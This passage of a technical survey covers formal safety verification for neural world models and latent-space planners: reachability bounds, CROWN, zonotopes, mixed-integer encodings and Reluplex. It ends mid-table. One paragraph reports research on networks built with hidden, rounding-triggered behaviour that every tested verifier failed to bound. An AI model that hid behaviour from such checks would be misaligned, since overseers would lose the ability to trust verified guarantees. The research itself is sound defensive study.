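# Formal verification of safety for neural-network world models and latent-space planners

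## World models, planners and what a safety proof claims

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before taking one, or to practise on predicted experience instead of real experience. Formal verification, which engineers first used on circuits and software, establishes a system's properties by mathematical proof. For an agent with a world model, the aim is to prove that the agent never enters a dangerous state, whatever permitted situation it starts from. This is hard because the predictions, and often the agent's whole description of its situation, come from networks with millions of learned parameters.

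### The parts of a world model

Most world models that work from camera images start by making the image smaller. An encoder network compresses it into a latent state, a vector of numbers far shorter than the image. The latent dynamics, a further network, takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Feeding its output back in as input, over and over, gives a rollout, which is an imagined future. Designers may add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image, and a reward or cost head, a small network that scores a latent state for how well it serves the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, define a world model by what it does: it builds an internal state from past observations and predicts how actions will change it. The decoder is optional on that definition. (Some verification work also uses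 the name for a renderer, a network that stands in for a camera.)

Dreamer, a family of agents from Google DeepMind, has all of these parts. In the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, usually known as Dreamer 3, a memory vector h summarises the past and a code z describes the present:

- memory: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))
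- encoder, when there is an image x(t): z(t) drawn from q(z | h(t), x(t))
- dynamics predictor, when there is none: ẑ(t) drawn from p(z | h(t))

The dynamics predictor must predict the code z from the memory h alone, so a rollout can continue without images. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image. The codes are discrete, and Hafner and colleagues mix one per cent of uniform noise into their distributions so that they never become deterministic. This helps training but complicates proof. Because every code keeps some small probability at every step, it is impossible to prove that the model can never produce a given code, and a safety claim has to be about probabilities instead.

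Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, divides the work in the same way but has larger components. Its encoder and decoder form a "tokenizer" for video. Its dynamics model, which runs four times for each predicted frame, is a transformer, the architecture used in large language models.

Joint-embedding models drop the decoder. They compare a predicted latent state with the encoding of the image that really came next, and never try to redraw the pixels. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduce the design to two formulas:

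- encoder: z(t) = enc(o(t))
- predictor: ẑ(t+1) = pred(z(t), a(t))

The encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. The predictor has about 10 million parameters and, on the harder tasks, takes the last three latent states as input instead of one. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next latent state. A useless encoder that maps every image to the same vector would also minimise this distance, so a further term pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. The model has no reward head either, so the user supplies an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state z(g). The planner then searches for a plan that minimises the squared distance between z(g) and the last latent state of the rollout.

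### How the agent chooses its actions

The most common planners search by random sampling. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of action sequences, rolls each one out in the world model, keeps those that score best, shifts the sampling distribution towards them, and draws again. Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences, keep 30, and repeat for up to 30 rounds. Each sequence covers five model steps, and each model step stands for five environment steps, so a plan looks 25 environment steps ahead and can take 45,000 predictions to find. The agent carries out the plan, takes a new image and plans again. This loop of planning a short way ahead, acting and replanning is called model predictive control (MPC), and many versions execute only the first few actions of each plan. The search is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it gets harder as the number of action dimensions grows.

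Because a world model is differentiable, a planner can also use gradients to choose actions. It starts with random actions, rolls them out, calculates how a small change in each action would affect the final cost, adjusts every action to lower that cost, and repeats. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, matched or beat the cross-entropy method this way in a tenth of the time, but only after retraining the world model on deliberately perturbed inputs. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, ran both kinds of planner on one latent model of a two-joint arm. The gradient-based planner succeeded in 83.5 per cent of trials and the cross-entropy method in 57 per cent, but the gradient-based planner took 426 milliseconds per step, compared with 67 for the cross-entropy method. Hybrids that alternate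 sampling with gradient steps have also shown promise, according to *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026).

Dreamer does its searching during training, when a policy network (the "actor") is trained on imagined rollouts, 16 steps long in Dreamer 3, while a critic network estimates the reward beyond them. The trained actor then picks each action from the current model state, with no lookahead. Dreamer 4 learned this way to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 actions, from recorded play alone. The choice of method makes a large difference for verification, because a trained policy is one more fixed network in the loop, whereas a sampling planner is a program with thousands of network calls and random draws, and its output can jump when the starting state moves slightly. Although the trained policy no longer rolls the world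 model forward, it can retain biases from the imagined experience it learned on, as Wang and colleagues observe.

### The safety property

Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states, U the set of unsafe states and T the horizon, the number of steps that the claim covers. Write x(t) for the state after t steps. The system is safe if

for every x(0) in X₀, every permitted disturbance and every t = 0, 1, …, T: x(t) is not in U.

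*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) gives the general pattern, in which every trajectory from a set of starting states must satisfy some specification. Safety is one type of specification. In the paper's example of an office robot, "never enter the conference room while it is occupied" is a safety property because a single violation refutes it. "Visit the break room at some point" is not a safety property, since the robot might always go later and no finite period of observation can rule that out.

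Testing checks only a sample of the starting states that a safety property covers. If an agent completes 1,000 runs from random starting states without an accident, then, with 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent for starting states drawn in the same way. It may still fail every time from particular starting states. Falsification, a directed search for failures, finds bugs more efficiently than random runs, but, as Manganaris and colleagues stress, finding no failures does not guarantee safety.

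A proof must cover infinitely many starting states, so verifiers usually compute with sets of states. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, take a fixed sequence of actions u and a box of possible starting states around the estimated state. The reachable set R(t) holds every state the system can be in at step t. R(0) is the box, and R(t+1) is the set of all f(x, u(t)) with x in R(t), where f is the dynamics model. The system is safe under those actions if no R(t) overlaps the unsafe set U.

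For a neural network, R(t) usually has too intricate a shape to compute exactly. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is sure to contain R(t) and is usually larger. A sequence of such sets over the horizon is called a reachable tube. If the over-approximation does not overlap U, neither does R(t), but if it does overlap U, the system may still be safe. For example, suppose the next state is relu(x) − ½·relu(x), where relu(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For x between −1 and 1, the next state lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, so its bounds on the difference are −0.5 to 1. If states above 0.8 are unsafe, the system is safe, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

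In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) consider a verifier that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Over-approximation is sound but incomplete. A search for counterexamples that returns "true" when it finds none is complete but unsound, because every safe system passes and so do some unsafe ones. Methods that are both sound and complete exist for some types of network, but the computation they require grows steeply with the size of the problem.

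Soundness is always relative to a mathematical object, which for nearly all current tools is a network computed with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use rounded numbers, so their results can depend on the precision used. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and every verifier they tested failed to bound what the deployed network computed. This matters mainly when the network's supplier may be malicious. In an honestly built world model, rounding is likely to be a much smaller problem than the model's prediction errors.

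### Bounded output, safety in the model, safety in the world

"Verified safety" can refer to claims of quite different strength. The weakest claim is that a network's output lies in a set Y for every input in a set X. It covers one pass through one network, and Shen and Chou call work of this type static verification. For example, a proof might show that a steering command stays within ten degrees, but a car steering at five degrees can still hit a wall.

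Safety inside the world model means that the closed loop of planner or policy and latent dynamics does not enter the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon. At each step, the planner or policy picks an action and the latent dynamics return the next state. A proof of this property applies only to trajectories generated by the world model, and it must track over-approximation errors from step to step, which is much harder than bounding a single output.

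Safety in the world concerns the real dynamics, which nobody has written down. Nath and colleagues express the relation between the two as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)) + e(t),

where s is the latent state that the encoder really produces, f the learned dynamics and e(t) the prediction error. A proof about f carries over to the world only with a bound on e(t), and for a model learned from data that bound is typically statistical, holding with a chosen probability.

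The error term matters because a planner may favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. It looks for actions with good predicted outcomes, and an action can look good because the prediction is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues measured this effect as a plan's distance to the goal in the simulator minus the distance the world model predicted. On a maze task, this gap grew during gradient-based planning, as plans improved in the model but failed in the simulator. The cross-entropy method showed practically no gap, so the gap depends on the planner as well as the model.

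In a simulated experiment by Nath and colleagues, enforcing a safety limit only on a model's predictions gave little assurance that the robot would obey it. The robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. When the planner applied this limit to its predicted trajectory with no margin for prediction error, the gripper stayed within it in 31 per cent of runs. Adding a calibrated margin raised the figure to 94 per cent.

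### Translating "unsafe" into a latent space

In a physical state, the gripper rule is one inequality, height below 9 centimetres. None of the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent state is the height, and there is no reason to expect one to be. The training objective has no preferred axes, because squared distance and a round Gaussian cloud both stay the same when the space rotates. The height may still be encoded in a combination of the numbers. Maes and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read physical quantities out of the latent state. On the cube task, a linear probe recovered the gripper's position with a correlation of 0.991. That is encouraging, but correlation measures average agreement and doesn't bound the worst-case error, which a safety proof must do.

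The set of initial states must also be translated into latent space. If each coordinate of an object's position is known to within one centimetre, the possible positions form a simple box in physical space. The corresponding latent set consists of the encodings of all the images those positions could produce. A box around one encoding may miss part of this set and may include many vectors that correspond to no image.

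Nath and colleagues learn the unsafe set from labeled images. They use the simulator's true state to label each image as violating or respecting a constraint, then train a small classifier that scores latent states. A state counts as safe only if it scores above a threshold, which they set using held-out violating images so that only a chosen small fraction would be misclassified as safe. This gives the planner a definite unsafe set in latent space. But the classifier that defines this set has a known error rate, so even a flawless proof that the agent avoids the set is still subject to that error rate.

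A classifier cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. Wang and colleagues distinguish a latent state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can have the same expected reward but differ in the fact that determines which action is safe. If the encoder gives both the same latent state, any boundary in latent space is wrong about one of them. The encoder may lose information about speed, because a single image shows little of it. In LeWorldModel's latent state for the cube task, even a nonlinear probe recovered the speed of the arm's joints with a correlation of only 0.386. The predictor partly compensates by using several past frames. Nath and colleagues instead append the differences between successive encodings to the latent state, which restores information about motion but gives the verifier a larger state to cover.

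## Bounding the states a learned model can reach

To compute a reachable tube, a verifier starts with a box of possible states and bounds the output of each network layer in turn, which produces a set that contains every possible next state. The verifier then uses this set as the input for the next step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, treats the policy π and the dynamics f as a single function, g(z) = f(z, π(z)), and bounds each coordinate of its output over the input set.

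Researchers have developed these methods mainly for neural feedback systems, in which a network controls a machine whose motion follows known equations. In a latent world model, a second network replaces the equations. The verifier can propagate sets through this network in the same way, but must bound many more nonlinear operations.

### Bounding one step

Interval arithmetic stores only a lower and an upper bound for each number. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b, and z lies in a box with centre c and half-widths r. The outputs then lie in a box with

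- centre: Wc + b
- half-widths: |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. At a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the interval. All this costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, but it discards every connection between one number and another. Take f(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) for z between −1 and 1. This is the absolute value of z, so its true range is [0, 1]. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so intervals give [0, 2]. To reach 2, z would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

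Linear relaxation keeps the connection to the input. CROWN, the best-known method of this type, bounds each output between two linear functions:

W_L z + b_L ≤ f(z) ≤ W_U z + b_U for every z in the box.

Linear layers need no approximation. A ReLU whose input x can have either sign, ranging from l < 0 to u > 0, is "unstable", and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

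CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the network's input remains, and only then inserts the box. For the absolute value, the upper lines are (z + 1)/2 and (1 − z)/2, which sum to 1 because z cancels. With α = 0, both lower lines are 0, so the result is [0, 1], the true range. But with α = 1 for the first term and α = 0 for the second, the lower bound is z, which can be as low as −1. Both results are sound, so a verifier can safely adjust the slopes by gradient descent to tighten its bounds.

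A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of directions, called generators, which form the columns of a matrix G:

{c + Ge : every entry of e lies between −1 and 1}.

The zonotope retains linear correlations between coordinates that depend on the same entry of e. A linear layer changes c to Wc + b and G to WG, with no loss of precision. Each unstable ReLU adds a generator to cover its approximation error. In the example, z = e₁, and the two ReLU terms become ¼ + ½e₁ + ¼e₂ and ¼ − ½e₁ + ¼e₃. The e₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving ½ + ¼e₂ + ¼e₃ and again the range [0, 1]. But a zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match the bend in a ReLU exactly. It also gains generators at every layer until the verifier merges some of them, and merging loosens the set.

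A star set adds linear constraints on the coefficients:

{c + Ve : Ce ≤ d}.

A star's constraints can cut off corners that a zonotope must include. They also let the verifier handle ReLU exactly by splitting the star where the input changes sign. The absolute value then gives one star for z ≤ 0, where f(z) = −z, and another for z ≥ 0, where f(z) = z. With k unstable ReLUs, splitting can produce 2ᵏ stars. To avoid this, the verifier can keep a single star and confine the ReLU's output y to a triangle, with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). Finding the largest value of a coordinate requires a linear program for a star, but only a sum of absolute values for a zonotope.

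A hybrid zonotope represents the separate cases as one set by adding two-valued variables. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The description of the set grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs, and every time step adds more of them. To cap this growth, the method replaces exact ReLUs with triangles. It scores each ReLU by the area of its triangle, −lu/2, which measures how much precision the replacement could lose.

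Taylor models suit smooth, curved functions. They consist of a polynomial p in the starting state, plus an interval I that contains everything the polynomial misses:

p(e) + I, or in the linear case c + Ae + I.

For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x(1 − x) by [0, 1], because both factors lie between 0 and 1. Writing x as ½ + e turns the product into ¼ − e², which shows the true range, [0, ¼]. The polynomial gives a tighter range because it keeps the dependence on the starting state, which the interval discards. Shen and Chou pass a linear Taylor model, c + Ae + I, through a network by treating the error r in I as an additional input. They apply CROWN to e and r together, with the same slopes in the upper and lower bounds, and then move the contribution of r into the new interval. The result again has the form c + Ae + I, so it can be used in the next step.

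Over many steps, the interval I can come to dominate the Taylor model. Shrink wrapping absorbs the interval into a new Taylor model. The simplest version draws a box around the whole set and starts again with one new variable per dimension. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), this tends to introduce significant error in high dimensions. The paper analyses controllers that run an optimisation at every step. To address the error, it wraps the machine's physical state and the optimiser's variables separately.

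### The wrapping effect

Bounds that are accurate at each step can still become useless over a long horizon. Suppose the initial states form a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the system rotates every point by 45 degrees about the square's center at each step. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. If the verifier continues from this box, the next step also rotates corners that no real state can reach, and the new enclosing box is wider by another factor of √2. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area, even though the true set is again the original square.

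This growth is called the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it in this example by rotating its generators. Many early tools analysed the network and the machine separately and passed sets back and forth between the two analyses. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the rapidly compounding errors of these tools to wrapping.

A one-dimensional system shows how much such a separation can loosen the bounds. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the controller sets u = −½x, so that the state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −½ and ½. Adding these two intervals puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because the addition ignores that u always pushes x toward zero. After ten steps, the computed interval is 58 times as wide as the first one, while the true interval has shrunk about a thousandfold. Substituting u = −½x before computing any bounds gives x(t+1) = ½x(t),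 and the computed interval then matches the true one.

### Splitting the starting set

A verifier can also tighten its bounds by cutting the starting set into pieces, propagating each piece separately and taking the union of the results. For the absolute value, even plain intervals become exact if the verifier cuts [−1, 1] at zero, because one of the two ReLUs outputs 0 on each piece. The union is sound if the pieces cover the whole starting set.

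*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefit of both joint analysis and splitting. Its method, Reach-LP, uses CROWN to bound the control as a linear function of the state, substitutes it into the equations of motion, and only then maximises and minimises each coordinate of the next state. The test system was a double integrator, a point with a position and a velocity, over five steps. Its controller had two hidden layers of five neurons each and imitated an MPC planner. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1, so 0 is a perfect match.

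| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, network and dynamics separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, starting set in 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, an earlier joint method | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set in 16 pieces | 670.26 | 12 |

Joint analysis reduced the error about 400-fold with no extra computation, and splitting reduced it by a further factor of 47 but took 15 times the computation. Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding type of optimisation. Its bounds are tighter on an unsplit set, but Reach-LP with 16 pieces was both faster and more accurate. An error of 34 is still large for a system with two states and ten hidden neurons, probably partly because the controller steers every trajectory towards the same point, so the true sets become tiny and any excess is large relative to them.

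Reach-LP also handled larger systems. It bounded the states of a quadrotor with six state variables over 12 steps in 0.11 seconds, and all 270 state variables in a model of a space station component in about 25 seconds. Both systems had linear equations of motion once the controller's output was given, so only a small controller network needed relaxing. A latent dynamics network adds nonlinear layers at every step, so these timings cannot be used to estimate the time needed for a world model with 270 latent variables.

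Splitting works best when the starting set has few dimensions, since halving every coordinate of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ pieces. Splitting selectively can make better use of the pieces. Everett and colleagues simulate a batch of sample trajectories, find the piece whose computed bounds extend furthest beyond the samples, cut it in half, and repeat. The guarantee still comes from the propagated sets, since the samples only determine which piece to split.

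### Unrolling several steps

One-step analysis, also called concrete reachability, draws a new box after each step. Symbolic reachability instead chains several copies of the model and bounds the last state directly in terms of the first. In the rotation example, ten chained steps form a single rotation by 450 degrees, which maps the square onto itself, so the verifier draws one box and gets the exact answer. Everett and colleagues suggested this approach as future work in 2021. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses the term "one-shot" when the chain covers the whole horizon.

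Unrolling more steps at once makes the problem larger, so verifiers often unroll a limited number, such as ten, enclose the reachable states in a box, and unroll ten more from there. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) uses this hybrid to analyse systems whose equations contain sines, cosines and products. Its tool, OvertPoly, places a grid over the region of interest and computes a lower and an upper bound for each nonlinear function at the grid points. Joining these bounds with flat pieces produces a band, the polyhedral enclosure, that contains the function's graph over that region. The tool then expresses the bands and the ReLU controller as constraints with integer variables, and a solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state coordinate that the constraints allow.

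Products need special care, because multiplying intervals discards the relation between the two factors. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, which rearranges to a linear lower bound, xy ≥ ay + bx − ab. This inequality and three similar ones form the McCormick envelope. On a model of a car, the envelope made the reachable set after five steps 56 per cent smaller than interval multiplication did, but took about 20 per cent more time. The same problem arises in transformer world models, whose attention layers multiply pairs of computed quantities.

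The full car benchmark has four states (two for position, plus heading and speed), a controller with 500 hidden neurons, and a horizon of 50 steps. OvertPoly verified it in 3,941 seconds using five blocks of ten unrolled steps. OVERTVerify, the earlier tool on which it builds, took 16,348 seconds, but OvertPoly's final set was looser, with about 60 per cent more volume. The difference in speed was greater on a six-state model of an aircraft's attitude. OVERTVerify exceeded three hours when unrolling just three steps, while OvertPoly stayed under three hours even with 20, although it lost much precision.

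Some of OvertPoly's speed comes from structure that a learned model may lack. In a cruise-control benchmark with six states, each equation depends on only two or three of them, and omitting the irrelevant constraints cut the running time from 186 seconds to 12. In a typical latent dynamics network, every output depends on every latent variable, so few constraints could be omitted.

### Working backward from the unsafe set

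Forward analysis asks where the system can go from its starting states. Backward analysis begins with the unsafe set and looks for the states that could lead into it. If none of them is a starting state, the system is safe over the horizon. When disturbances are possible, a state may have several successors, and there are two different sets to compute:

- may-reach set: states from which at least one possible successor lies in the target
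- must-reach set: states from which every possible successor lies in the target

To prove safety, the verifier must over-approximate the may-reach set of the unsafe region. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier must under-approximate the goal's must-reach set, so that the result excludes every state from which the system might miss the goal.

Running a network backward is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output. If a ReLU returns 0, its input could have been any negative number, so the backward set quickly becomes unbounded. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) avoids inverting the network. It first ignores the controller and finds a box around all states from which some permitted action leads to the target. It then encodes the controller over that box in the usual forward direction and solves for the states where the controller's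 action could lead to the target. *DRIP* (2022) repeats the calculation, using each result as the new search region. A smaller region allows a tighter relaxation of the network, which gives a smaller result.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends this refinement to nonlinear dynamics and combines it with forward analysis. For a horizon of T steps, FABRIC runs F steps forward from the starting set and B steps backward from the unsafe set, with F + B = T. The system is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set avoids all the backward sets. On the aircraft attitude model, repeated refinement made the five-step backward set about 200 times smaller. The refined set was about 3,000 times smaller than the one from the 2022 nonlinear method, which often ran out of time and so returned loose bounds.

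The benefit of combining forward and backward analysis depended on the problem. For an easy benchmark, a cart with four states, forward analysis alone proved safety in 2 seconds, while FABRIC took 6.4. For the car with the largest controller (1,000 hidden neurons), FABRIC cut the time from 2,928 seconds to 409. Only three of the 50 steps ran backward in that test, which suggests that the last few forward steps had been by far the slowest. For the aircraft model with the smallest controller, the time to prove safety fell by less, from 6,980 seconds to 4,001. FABRIC took longer than forward analysis alone to prove that the aircraft reached its goal, because the must-reach set needs repeated checks.

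### Splitting within the horizon

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines linear relaxation, unrolling and splitting in a tool called CLIPPER. The tool encloses each polyhedral band between two linear functions, so CROWN-style bounds can pass through the controller and the machine's equations in one calculation on a graphics processor. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER uses branch and bound, which can split the range of a neuron's input or a state coordinate at any step of the horizon. With the same limit of 96 pieces, splitting states along the way gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting set.

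Some wrapping remains even with unrolling. The verifier needs the range of a ReLU's input before it can bound the ReLU with lines, and CLIPPER gets these ranges from a preliminary pass that computes a box at every step. If the boxes are too wide, the linear bounds will be loose. CLIPPER also reports its final sets as boxes, whereas CORA, an established tool, can use polynomial zonotopes, which have curved sides and can rotate with the system.

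The table shows how many seconds three tools took on the eight benchmark problems whose specifications hold. The specifications require avoiding unsafe states, reaching a goal, or both.

| System | States | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| Cart | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562.0 | 2.0 |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 13.3 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | inconclusive |
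| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | unsupported | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |

CLIPPER was faster than OvertPoly wherever both applied, by a factor of about 50 on the car and 800 on the cart. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and both navigation problems. In all three, the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns, and Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping probably slowed CLIPPER. CORA's results vary between studies, perhaps because they depend on its settings. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, CORA failed to verify the cart, and the software crashed on the car problem.

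None of the six tools in the full comparison could verify the quadrotor or the spacecraft. The spacecraft has four state variables, the same number as the cart that CLIPPER verified in under a second, so the number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify.

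## Encoding the model and the plan as constraints

When an over-approximated set overlaps the unsafe region, set propagation cannot determine whether the agent can reach an unsafe state or the bound is just too loose. A constraint solver can determine which is true because it works with an exact description of the network. The verifier writes every layer as equations and inequalities, adds the requirement that the agent reaches an unsafe state, and runs the solver to find values that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution gives a full trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the agent cannot reach an unsafe state in the model.

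### One ReLU as four inequalities

A linear layer is already a set of equations. A ReLU, y = max(x, 0), is harder because it follows one straight line when x is negative and another when x is positive, and linear constraints alone cannot express "one or the other". Mixed-integer programming, which solves linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, gets round this with a binary variable δ that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. If x always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the constraints are:

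- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the first and last inequalities force y = x, and since y ≥ 0, x cannot be negative. If δ = 0, the second and third force y = 0, and since y ≥ x, x cannot be positive. The remaining inequality in each case only restates a known bound, so the encoding has exactly the same solutions as the ReLU. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used an encoding of this type to find how large an input disturbance a network can tolerate. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, adapted it to networks that predict motion.

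The bounds l and u usually come from set propagation. Wei and Liu use interval arithmetic. If the bounds show that x is never negative, the equation y = x replaces all four inequalities, and if they show that x is never positive, y = 0 replaces them. Neither case needs a binary variable, so tight bounds shrink the problem before the solver starts.

### How branch and bound reaches an exact answer

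Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound. They first let every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. Each ReLU then becomes the triangle that star sets use, because the largest y that any δ allows lies on the triangle's upper edge. The relaxed problem has all the solutions of the original and some extra ones, so its maximum can be too high but never too low.

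For example, take f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − ½) for x between −1 and 1, and suppose that values above 0.6 are unsafe.

1. **Bound.** The relaxed maximum is 0.75, at x = ½. There the first ReLU has δ = 0.75, so it is neither on nor off. Since 0.75 is above 0.6, the question is still open.
2. **Check a real input.** Running the actual network at x = ½ gives 0.5. The true maximum therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.75.
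3. **Branch.** If the first ReLU is off, x is at most 0 and f is 0. If it is on, its output is exactly x, and the new linear program gives a maximum of 0.5.
4. **Conclude.** Both branches stay below 0.6, so the property holds. The input from step 2 reaches 0.5, so 0.5 is also the exact maximum.

If the limit had been 0.4, step 2 would have found a counterexample, and the search would have stopped there.

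Each split fixes one ReLU. Once every ReLU on a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and the linear program is exact, so the procedure always ends with a definite answer. With k unstable ReLUs, it may need 2ᵏ branches. In practice, a solver drops a branch as soon as its bound falls on the safe side of the limit, so it avoids building most of the tree when the bounds are good but very little of it when they are poor. At x = 0, a triangle built on bounds of −1 and 1 lets y rise to 0.5, while one built on −1,000 and 1,000 lets it rise to 500. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) therefore focuses on the bounds and propagates them through the machine's linear dynamics as well as the network's layers.

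The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN replaces the linear program with CROWN's bounds. These are usually looser on any one branch, but a graphics processor can compute them for many branches at once. According to *BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024), verifiers based on mixed-integer or linear programming scaled poorly partly because they could make little use of graphics processors.

### Reluplex: splitting only when necessary

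A satisfiability solver searches for any solution, not the best one. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logic engine, which tries cases, with a procedure for arithmetic. If the logic engine receives each ReLU as an either-or statement, the number of cases can double with each ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to postpone most of these case splits.

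Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first treats them as unrelated. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, adjusts the variables until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex then looks for a ReLU whose output does not match its input and changes one of the two variables to fix the mismatch. If this breaks a linear constraint, the simplex method repairs it, and the process repeats. The solver splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times.

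Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes relu(x) + relu(−x), which is again the absolute value of x. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The solver raises the output to 0.5, which requires one of the ReLU outputs, say the first, to be 0.5 too. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which makes x = 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5. The second ReLU's output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found a valid x without splitting on any ReLU.

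The main test of Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, taking about 11 minutes per network. A property about distant, slower aircraft was much harder. The solver proved it for 41 networks in 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. For another property it found violations in 35 networks, but inspection showed that the behaviour was acceptable. All of these properties concern a network's output for a given input, and do not cover what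 happens to the aircraft afterwards.

Solving time depended much more on the number of splits than on the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues ran eight simple queries on two of the networks with a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each, without splitting, and timed out on the five that needed splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It tightens its bounds as it runs, and splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. It uses rounded arithmetic for speed, with periodic error checks, so its proofs are not strictly sound. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common as image encoders.

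### Unrolling the model over time

The verifier covers a horizon of T steps by chaining T copies of the dynamics network's constraints, as in symbolic reachability. This avoids the wrapping effect.

This encoding can require many binary variables. A dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units has 288 ReLUs, so unrolling it over ten steps gives 2,880 ReLUs and up to 2,880 binary variables. A policy network would add its own units at every step. Stable ReLUs need no binary variables, but they reduce the total less as the horizon grows. The verifier identifies them by propagating bounds through the copies of the network, and those bounds widen from step to step. Later copies therefore tend to have a larger share of unstable ReLUs and a looser triangle relaxation for each one.

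### One encoding, two questions

The same constraints can serve to check an agent or to choose its actions. Only the quantities that the solver may vary are different.

| | Verification | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | anywhere in the allowed set | the current state |
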